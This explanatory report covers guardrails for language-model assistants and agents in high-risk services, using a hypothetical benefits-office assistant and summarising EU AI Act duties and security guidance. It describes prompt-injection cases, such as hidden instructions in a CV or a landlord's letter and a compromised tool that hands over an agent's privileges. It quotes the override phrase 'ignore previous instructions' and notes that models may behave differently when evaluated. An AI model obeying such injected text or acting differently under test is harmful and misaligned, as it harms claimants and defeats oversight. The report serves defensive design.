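# Guardrails for language models, retrieval systems and AI agents in high-risk applications

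## What guardrails are and where they sit in a system

Guardrails are checks and limits that an organisation places around a language model so that a wrong, unsafe or unauthorised output does not become a harm. They sit outside the model's own training. A guardrail may restrict what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what it can do to other software. Guardrails matter most in high-risk applications, the uses in which an error can seriously harm a person's health, safety, rights or livelihood. (The EU AI Act gives that term a narrower legal meaning.)

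Some sources use the term more narrowly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reserves "guardrails" for components that monitor and constrain an agent's behaviour, and lists access controls, human approvals and logging separately. The broad sense includes all of these, which suits anyone designing a whole system, because a permission setting can often do a filter's job better.

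Suppose a public benefits office uses an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant answers claimants' questions, looks up the rules, drafts eligibility decisions and prepares payments. Each month the office receives 100,000 messages and the assistant drafts 10,000 decisions, some of which lead to payments. The assistant can access the office's rulebook, the claimant's file, and whatever claimants upload, such as payslips and landlords' letters. A wrong refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay the month's rent, and a wrong award can leave a family owing money to the state a year later.

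### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

A language model on its own generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). If a claimant asks for the savings limit, the model produces a likely answer from patterns in its training text, without looking anything up. The limit may have changed since training, or the figure may belong to another country's scheme, but the answer will read as smoothly as a correct one.

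Such plausible but incorrect statements are usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to training and evaluation that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then expects 0.2 points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess. If the test deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the expected score from guessing would be 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, the same as abstaining. The paper recommends rescoring established benchmarks so that they stop penalising uncertainty.

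*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input, given formal definitions of both. Human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. However, there is some evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The 2024 proof covers all possible inputs, so it doesn't establish how often a model errs on a few hundred questions about housing support. That rate might be low, but an office still has to plan for some errors.

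Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the common remedy for stale knowledge. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives, so that the model can use them in its answer. The answer then depends on the documents, so even an accurate summary of a repealed benefits rule can mislead a claimant. IMDA reports that Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built a system to fill in security questionnaires and found early on that it gave inaccurate answers when the collection held several versions of a document, some of them expired. Old questionnaires based on expired documents caused the same problem.

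Documents can also contain prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a software request. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. A landlord's letter to the benefits office could hide instructions in the same way, using white text on a white page. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the list of risks kept by the software-security organisation OWASP, says that injected text can work even if people cannot see it. It also says that neither RAG nor fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) fully removes the weakness.

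David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. He thinks it's quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises reducing its likelihood and consequences instead.

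*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. Success rates had been falling, and newer models may resist attacks better. The figure also covers inputs designed to get round safeguards of any kind, so it does not directly give the rate for landlords' letters.

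An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as read a record or make a payment. IMDA lists the new ways this can go wrong: the model may plan steps that cannot achieve the task, call a tool that does not exist, pick the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. An error in one step can also affect later steps. If the benefits assistant misreads a weekly wage as a monthly one and saves it to the claimant's file, later steps will rely on that figure, and the draft decision and the payment will both be wrong.

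All of this can happen without an attacker. When there is one, the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because it shows only actions by a trusted agent. The scenario shows why every added tool or data source matters, including minor ones.

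### Why training the model is not enough

Developers try to remove many of these failures from the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" during development from external ones that operators apply when the system runs. Guardrails are external safeguards. During training, developers reward answers that human raters like and teach the model to refuse known attacks. Both methods help, but raters' approval is a flawed proxy for good behaviour, and attackers keep finding attacks that the training didn't cover.

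The model's developer did not train it on the benefits office's rules about who may see which claimant's file or how large a payment a junior caseworker may release. An office that rents its model usually cannot retrain it, but it can change a payment rule outside the model in an afternoon and test the change before anyone relies on it.

Operators add layers of external checks to a trained model so that if one layer fails, another may still work. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues report that it strengthens protection, but that attacks built to break each layer in turn can defeat several at once.

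### The path of one request

A claimant writes that her employer cut her hours in March and asks whether she can get help with the rent. She attaches a payslip and a letter from her landlord. In a system with a full set of guardrails, her request would go through these steps.

1. An input filter examines her message before the model receives it. It looks for attempts to override the office's instructions and for content that the assistant should not handle alone.
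2. Retrieval controls determine which documents can reach the model. They admit the current version of the housing rules and this claimant's file, keep out everyone else's, and mark the landlord's letter as untrusted.
3. The model receives the office's instructions, the message and the documents. It produces a reply, a draft decision and a proposed tool call to prepare a payment of $310. Its safety training has its effect at this point.
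4. A grounding check tests whether the retrieved sources support the claims in the draft. If the draft relies on an income limit, the cited rule has to contain that limit.
5. An output filter examines the text on its way to the claimant, for instance for another person's details. Links and images need attention too, because, as Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, explain, a crafted image address can carry private data to an attacker when the page fetches the image.
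6. A policy engine, software outside the model that decides by fixed rules whether a tool call may run, receives the payment request. It can allow the request, block it or send it to a person.
7. At the approval gate the payment waits until an authorised caseworker approves or rejects it.
8. A log records each step: the message, the documents, the verdicts of the checks, the tool call and the caseworker's name. The log stops nothing by itself. Without it, though, nobody could work out in June why a payment went wrong in March.

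Real requests do not always follow the numbered steps in order. A simple question about opening hours never reaches the policy engine. An agent repeats the middle steps many times, because the result of each tool call returns to the model as new text. That text can carry an injection, just as a letter can, and checking only the claimant's first message would miss it. Some agents also keep a memory between conversations, and Díaz and colleagues warn that an instruction stored there can influence later, unrelated requests. Reading a record through a tool call also needs authorisation, so the policy engine may have to run long before any payment comes up.

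Checks can break down. If the policy engine is offline when the payment request arrives, the payment should wait. Engineers call this failing closed, which means the system refuses an action when the check that should authorise it is unavailable or uncertain.

### Instructions, guard models and deterministic checks

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never reveal another claimant's details". Such instructions shape ordinary behaviour well enough to be worth writing, but they cannot guarantee that the model will obey, because it receives them in the same stream as the text they are supposed to govern. Clearly marking documents as data makes an injection harder, as David C notes, but the model still has to interpret the marking. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" prompt-level safeguards.

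A guard model is a separate model that classifies text or actions as allowed or not. It can detect attacks in wording that nobody anticipated, and it can take context into account. Díaz and colleagues say that guard models make attacks considerably harder but give no absolute guarantee, because new attacks can get past them and their failures are hard to predict. A guard model offers a good detection rate on the kinds of cases its makers tested.

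Deterministic checks follow fixed rules and give the same result for the same input. In one of Díaz and colleagues' examples, a policy engine blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. If an injected instruction causes the model to request a $5,000 purchase, the engine still blocks it. Auditors can read such a rule, and testers can check it with purchases of $499 and $501.

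IMDA prefers deterministic safeguards to instructions in the prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. One reason is that an operator can withhold a tool from an agent or make it read-only, and no later prompt can undo that. Another is that building a required procedure into the workflow is more reliable than asking the model to follow it. System-level rules also apply to every user, whereas prompts vary from one user to the next. IMDA accepts model-based checks for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which takes too many forms to list.

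The preference for deterministic guardrails is sound, but a deterministic rule can still be wrong. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is deterministic and nearly useless, because an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Fixed rules work when software can identify the danger from exact data, such as an amount, an account number or the name of a tool, but they do badly when the danger depends on meaning or purpose. Díaz and colleagues mention an agent that reads a document and then sends an email, which may contain the summary the user asked for or a stolen copy of the document. Rules also depend on accurate inputs. If the assistant has entered the wrong income, an income test will return the wrong result every time.

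### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks works. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that a check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases that it stops. Neither is enough on its own, because a filter that blocks every message has a miss rate of zero but also stops every good one.

The number of bad messages matters as much as the filter's error rates. Suppose that 1,000 of the office's 100,000 monthly messages are ones the input filter should stop, and that the filter has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2% (all invented figures). It catches 950 bad messages and lets 50 through. It also stops 1,980 of the 99,000 good messages, so about two in every three messages it stops are good. If only 100 messages were bad, the same filter would catch 95 of them and stop 1,998 good ones. A caseworker reviewing the blocked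 messages would then find about 21 good messages for every bad one.

Deterministic checks also have false-negative and false-positive rates. A rule that holds every payment above $500 for review misses a wrong payment of $499 and delays a correct one of $501.

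## What laws, regulators and security agencies require

The EU AI Act is binding law, and authorities can fine those who break it. The joint guidance from six security agencies, Singapore's framework and the publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are advice, but a supplier must follow them if its contract with a buyer requires it.

Even binding law rarely specifies particular guardrails. The AI Act mostly sets outcomes, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy or oversight that works "effectively", and leaves organisations to decide how to reach them. For the benefits office to comply, someone has to show that its own combination of checks leaves an acceptable amount of risk, because installing a standard list of filters isn't enough.

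### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and when

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways, one of which is having a use listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The annex also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so an assistant that drafts eligibility decisions in an EU country would very probably be high-risk.

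The other way is to be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. A component counts only if it has a safety function. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety function. The provider must now intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A chat assistant that only helps someone operate a machine does not qualify just because it is built into the machine.

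The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The benefits assistant is a stand-alone system, so as of October 2026 the office has just under fourteen months before the rules apply.

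The Omnibus explains the delay in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons. Technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were both late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The late standards matter particularly for guardrails because they are supposed to supply the technical detail that the Act leaves out. Until they arrive, providers have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

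During the delay, the office must still follow benefits law, which governs who is entitled to what, and data-protection law, which governs the claimant's file. Claimants can appeal a wrong refusal made in November 2026 just as they could one made in 2028.

### What the provider must build

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If the benefits office buys a finished assistant, the supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office builds the assistant itself on a rented model, it will probably be both. IMDA also describes this combination in its account of who is responsible for agents. The office should establish which role it has before it signs any contract, because Articles 9 and 12 to 15 place their main duties on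 the provider.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. A landlord's letter with hidden instructions for the model is foreseeable by now, so a provider would struggle to justify leaving that risk out of its assessment.

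The article also sets an order of preference for those measures. The provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for risks that it cannot remove, and gives the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. Suppose the risk is that an injected instruction causes the assistant to pay a stranger. Removing the assistant's ability to enter a new bank account is a design measure. Holding changed accounts for a caseworker is a control. A warning in the manual is information, and a provider that offers only this has skipped the first two steps.

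After these steps, the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act sets no numerical limit, but it requires testing before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. For example, the hypothetical input filter that misses 5% of bad messages would fail if the provider had set a maximum miss rate of 3%. Raising the limit to 6% after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting it first. But Article 9 does not stop a provider from choosing a lenient threshold at the outset, so an assessor should ask for the reasons behind the threshold as well as the test result.

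**Article 12** requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records serve three purposes: spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), so the provider of a benefits assistant has to derive the list from the three purposes. If the log recorded the final answer but omitted the retrieved documents, it would be hard to tell whether a wrong income limit came from the model or from an expired rulebook.

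**Article 13** requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it can create risks, and the oversight measures it needs. This affects guardrails because a deployer can't compensate for a weakness it doesn't know about. For example, the office could send claims from self-employed people straight to a caseworker if it knew from the instructions that the assistant handles them badly.

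Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The design must help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. That is a modest requirement, and research on whether overseers actually catch errors is more useful for designing an approval step.

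Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest to that with remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, an approval gate for payments is one way to comply, and probably the obvious one for the benefits office. Other law may be stricter. EU data-protection law, for example, restricts decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing.

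Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain them throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's summary, the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system should withstand errors and faults, and security measures should address attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err). Prompt injection seems closely related to adversarial examples. Since nobody knows how to prevent it completely, an appropriate level of security will have to include limits on what a successful injection can do.

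*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. In the benefits example, the assistant might state the savings limit correctly 99% of the time but misread 5% of payslips. No single accuracy figure would describe it well, and the Act does not settle which figure the provider should declare. A sensible provider would report accuracy separately for each task and for the groups of claimants most exposed to errors.

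### What the deployer must do

The office has its own duties even if it buys everything from vendors. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "That is the vendor's job" among the misconceptions its author meets when preparing deployers for the Act. The author repeatedly finds the same gaps in evidence, and expects the main test to be whether an organisation can show how it uses, monitors and logs each system, and how it escalates problems.

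Article 26 sets out most of these duties. The deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior caseworker who can see that a draft refusal is wrong, but needs a manager's permission to change it, has too little authority to oversee the system well. Support presumably includes enough time for oversight.

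The deployer must also ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. The benefits office controls its own rulebook, so it is responsible for keeping repealed rules out of the collection. It has less control over what claimants upload, but it can reject unreadable files.

If the office has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The office can realistically suspend an assistant only if its guardrails include a way to switch it off that staff know how to use and that doesn't stop payments caseworkers have already approved.

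Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short here. If the office discovers an overpayment a year after the award, it will need the original payslip, the draft and the caseworker's decision to work out who made the mistake. The retention period should therefore follow the time limits for appeals and recovery, as far as data-protection law permits.

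Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Public authorities must also comply with registration rules and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Both duties suit deterministic checks. An authority can put the notice in a fixed part of every decision letter, so that the model cannot omit it, and can check registration during procurement.

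### Where EU law does name guardrails

The Omnibus prohibits certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A system can fall under the ban even if its provider never intended such output, when the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

According to a recital in the Omnibus, safeguards "could include" refusal training, output controls, "runtime prompt guardrails", content classification and filtering, usage restrictions and abuse detection. This is about as specific as EU law gets about which safeguards to use, and the measures are only examples. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them.

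A provider could install every item on the list and still fall short if a simple change of wording defeats the filters. The test of adequacy resembles the rest of the Act in this respect. It also has an advantage over a fixed list, which could oblige providers to keep a filter long after attackers had learned to evade it. But this flexibility means providers cannot be certain in advance that an authority will accept their choice.

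### Health and finance

Rules for particular sectors can alter these duties. In health, AI embedded in a medical device is subject to both the AI Act and medical-device law, and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit specific AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. This is meant to spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice without lowering the level of protection. The Act classifies a system by what its provider intends it to do, so a hospital assistant that only books appointments would be treated differently from software that helps to diagnose a disease.

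Article 26 makes a similar concession to deployers in finance. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law is deemed to have met the Act's general monitoring duty, and it keeps the AI logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The bank still needs competent overseers and must notify people whose creditworthiness the system assesses. Singapore's finance paper on agents, SAFR, is non-binding.

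### What the six security agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. Its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice.

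The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Before adopting an agent for repetitive work, they say, an organisation should consider other solutions, including abolishing a process that has little value. If the benefits office wants an agent to copy figures between two forms, for example, it might do better to merge the forms.

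The agencies are cautious partly because each added tool gives attackers another opening and because an agent's parts can fail in combination. In one of their scenarios, agents keep handing unclear subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool that spreads harmful instructions.

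The agencies' most important argument is about testing. Existing evaluations may give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reflect real conditions. Models may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. The agencies conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If they are right, an office could test its assistant thoroughly and still have little idea how it will behave when something goes wrong.

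They recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access in stages as evidence accumulates. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

### What Singapore's framework advises

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It too is guidance, and IMDA calls it a living document. Unlike the six agencies, IMDA plans for agents in high-stakes work. It recommends requiring a person's approval at significant checkpoints, such as payments, permanent deletion of data, and final decisions in health care or law.

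In IMDA's approach, risk depends on how an organisation designs and uses an agent. The severity of an error depends on the field of work, the data the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood of an error rises with the complexity of the task and the agent's autonomy and exposure to outside systems. An organisation can change several of these factors. For example, removing the benefits assistant's write access reduces the damage a misread payslip can do, but not how often the assistant misreads one.

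IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical, so it concentrates approval on the actions that matter most. If a caseworker needed ten minutes to review each of the office's 10,000 monthly drafts, the work would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly eleven full-time staff. The office might consider that time justified for decisions about someone's rent, but it would be harder to justify for every search of the rulebook.

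IMDA warns that some risk will always remain, even with checkpoints, and leaves each organisation to judge whether it can tolerate that risk. It also advises that some tasks suit a deterministic workflow (a fixed sequence of steps) better than an agent.

### Whether agents belong in high-risk work

The two documents give conflicting advice on the benefits assistant. An eligibility decision is sensitive and not low-risk, so on a plain reading the six agencies would advise against using an agent for it. IMDA would allow the agent to prepare the decision but require a caseworker to approve it. The EU AI Act permits high-risk systems that meet its requirements, whether or not they are agents.

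The conflict is smaller in practice than these summaries suggest, because several of IMDA's own examples are cautious. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, agents extract information from customers' financial documents and draft memos on the source of the customers' wealth. The agents start only when a fixed workflow triggers them and have no authority to make decisions. Dayos, a business software company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles the easiest 60% alone and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes, so Dayos in effect follows the six agencies' rule for its most dangerous work.

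The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, computes and pays salaries, although IMDA describes the process as high-stakes. The human resources director authorises limits on the agent before each monthly cycle, and secure hardware blocks any action outside them. IMDA explains these controls in detail but gives no error rates, so its account shows that the company considers the arrangement workable but not how often it goes wrong.

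In the six agencies' guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners limit agents to low-risk tasks but also recommend human approval, together with agreement among several agents, for "high stakes actions". One can reconcile the two positions, because an agent with a low-risk task, such as tidying a shared folder, may occasionally propose a drastic action, such as deleting a critical record. The agencies specifically advise designers to prevent agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier activities on their own. Still, a reader who looked only at the list of controls might think the agencies accept agents in high-stakes work.

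The two sides disagree about how much an organisation can rely on testing and human checkpoints. IMDA's approach gets useful work from the assistant at little extra risk if a caseworker reliably catches bad drafts, but the checkpoint adds little protection if the caseworker approves every draft. The agencies' doubts about validation apply most strongly to an agent that chooses its own steps from many tools. They apply less to a model that fills in one draft from documents that fixed software has selected and has no tool for making payments.

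The benefits office could build eligibility work as a fixed sequence in which software retrieves the current rules and the claimant's file, the model writes a draft, and a caseworker decides. Because the model would not choose any actions, much of the agencies' objection to agents would no longer apply, although wrong drafts and automation bias would remain risks. The office could reserve agents for tasks such as finding gaps in its public guidance, where a mistake would do little harm. The six agencies' caution seems right, on present evidence, for an agent that prepares and releases payments by itself.

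### NIST's voluntary documents

NIST's best-known contribution is its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which the six agencies list among their further resources. The voluntary framework sorts the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the use and the people it may affect), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on the measurements). A companion profile from 2024 applies the framework to generative AI. Like the AI Act, the two documents don't require a particular guardrail, such as a specific filter or approval step, but unlike the Act, they carry no penalties.

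In April 2026 NIST published a concept note on critical infrastructure. A concept note sets out an agency's plans for future guidance and creates no duties, so an operator of a power grid or a water system shouldn't cite it as proof that a design is safe.

NIST's older *Zero Trust Architecture* is more directly relevant to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend aligning controls on agents with established security frameworks, including this one. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even if it comes from inside the organisation's network. If the benefits assistant has permission to read one claimant's file in the morning, it still needs permission to read another's in the afternoon.

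### What counts as evidence

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests for Article 14 ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that the benefits assistant has a stop button, but finding out whether caseworkers notice errors takes an experiment, such as slipping known errors into a batch of drafts. A checklist alone is weak evidence when a missed error can lead to someone losing their home.

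AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to help organisations implement Article 14. It is based on the Act's 2024 text, so users should compare it with the amended version. For Article 15, Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, provides a checklist that covers documentation of accuracy, error rates and limits, as well as reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. Its items take yes-or-no answers, so they establish that a report exists, but someone still has to read it and decide whether the results are good enough.

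The table below applies the Act's duties to the benefits assistant. The Act does not prescribe any of the guardrails listed, so they are options. The evidence is what a careful assessor could reasonably request.

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Who owes it | Guardrails that can serve it | Evidence an assessor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks and judge the remainder acceptable (Article 9) | Provider | Removal of unneeded tools; payment limits in a policy engine; approval gates | List of hazards with the control for each; thresholds dated before the tests; reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
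| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | Logs of messages, retrieved documents, verdicts of checks and tool calls | One past decision reconstructed from its logs |
| Inform the deployer (Article 13) | Provider | Filters that send unsuitable cases to a caseworker, based on the stated limits | Instructions for use, with known weaknesses and oversight measures |
| Enable effective human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out where needed | Approval gate; override; stop control | Results of a trial with planted errors; record of a stop drill |
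| Achieve appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | Provider | Retrieval controls; grounding checks | Error rates for each task and the test cases behind them |
| Withstand faults and attacks (Article 15) | Provider | Input filters; guard models; narrow permissions; checks that fail closed | Results of injection tests; record of a test with the policy engine offline |
| Follow the instructions and control input data (Article 26) | Deployer | Version control for the rulebook; checks on uploaded files | Current settings compared with the instructions; sample of the documents in use |
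| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | Approval rights limited to trained caseworkers | Training records; list of who may approve or overturn a decision |
| Monitor, suspend use and report incidents (Article 26) | Deployer | Alerts; stop control; manual procedure for urgent payments | Incident records; contact list; timed suspension drill |
| Keep logs for a suitable period, generally at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | Automatic retention rules; logs that the assistant cannot alter | Retention policy with its reasons; an old log retrieved on request |
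| Inform claimants and comply with registration rules (Article 26) | Deployer; registration applies to public authorities | Fixed notice in every decision letter; registration check before purchase | Sample letters; entry in the EU database |

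## Working out which guardrails an application needs

To choose guardrails, an organisation has to list everything its system can produce or do, describe the harm that an error in each case could cause, and decide how much of the job to give the model. It then scores the remaining risks and writes a testable requirement for each risk that needs a control.

### Listing outputs and actions

The list should name actions rather than tools, because a single tool can enable many different actions, as Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. For example, the benefits office's connection to its case-management software might let the assistant read a file, add a note, change a bank account and close a claim. An entry that just reads "case-management tool" would hide the change of bank account, which is the action a thief would want most.

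Some outputs are easy to overlook, such as a note the assistant saves to a file or a search query it sends to an outside service. The list should also include failures to act. For example, if a claimant writes that bailiffs are coming tomorrow and the assistant replies with only the usual processing time, she may lose her home even if the reply is accurate.

A system is too broad to assess if nobody can finish the list. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recommends agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. The extreme case is a computer-use agent, which operates a screen by clicking and typing and, as IMDA notes, can do whatever a person could do with the same computer and browser. *AGENTSAFE*, a 2025 framework for governing agents, also profiles what an agent can do before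 mapping its risks.

### Describing the harm

For each item on the list, the office writes down whom an error would harm and how badly, whether anyone could undo it, how soon somebody would notice it, and whether untrusted text can influence the item.

Doshi and colleagues work out whom an error would harm by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. Analysts list everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and what each person values. They then turn each value into a possible loss and look for behaviour that could cause it. In the paper's example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. A calendar agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The agent resolved the clash, and no attacker was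 involved. Analysts who considered only scheduling would probably have missed the danger.

An error may be reversible for the office but not for the claimant. An appeal can reverse a refusal of housing support, but not an eviction that happened in the meantime. The office can recover an overpayment, but the family then has to find the money. Assessments of reversibility should therefore consider the claimant's situation rather than rely on the office's accounts.

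A claimant learns of a refusal when she reads the letter, but an overpayment may go unnoticed for a year. An error that looks minor may take the longest to discover. If the assistant wrongly tells someone that her savings are too high to qualify, and she never applies, the office has no claim, decision or appeal to review.

IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through the system. For instance, if the assistant saves a figure from a landlord's letter in the claimant's file, that figure can affect a payment a week later, even if the payment step never reads the letter.

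### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA judges the severity of an error by factors that include reversibility and the agent's scope of action. Scope covers whether an agent can only read data or also change it, and whether it chooses from a few predefined tools or can do almost anything. For example, an assistant that can read bank details might leak them, but it needs write access to replace them with a thief's.

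Autonomy, system complexity and third-party components affect how likely an application is to go wrong. An agent that plans its own workflow is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. Complexity grows when several agents make decisions or feed results back to one another, or when other factors combine, such as a difficult task and high autonomy. Third-party agents add risk because the buyer may not be able to see or control how they work. If a supplier cannot provide logs of tool calls, for example, IMDA suggests looking for another solution or narrowing the use, perhaps by withholding sensitive data from the agent.

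Access to external systems affects both severity and likelihood, because attackers can get in through those systems and errors can spread to them. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, gives its internal agents as much company information as possible. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it prepared a separate dataset and had staff vet messages before the agent received them. The benefits assistant deals with outsiders from its first day, and staff could not vet all 100,000 messages it receives each month.

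The factors have no weights, so two careful assessors could reach different ratings, but they can at least check that they have considered the same kinds of harm. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the EU AI Act uses risk tiers such as "high" and "limited", while Singapore's framework classifies risks by their consequences. Singapore's categories are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. An assessor who looks for unfairness might find, for instance, that most wrong refusals go to self-employed claimants, even though the overall error rate is low.

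### Deciding how much to give the model

The office can now decide whether to drop each function, build it in ordinary software, let the model advise, or let the model act.

An application should leave out a function if an error could do serious harm and the benefit is small. One example would be guessing from a message's tone whether a claimant is lying. Doshi and colleagues accept that agents may be unsuitable for some high-stakes settings.

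Ordinary software suits any step with exact rules and structured inputs. For example, calculating an award from a confirmed income is arithmetic, so using a language model only adds a chance of error.

If a task requires reading or writing free text and an error would have serious consequences, the model should advise a person who makes the decision and has the time and knowledge to disagree with the model.

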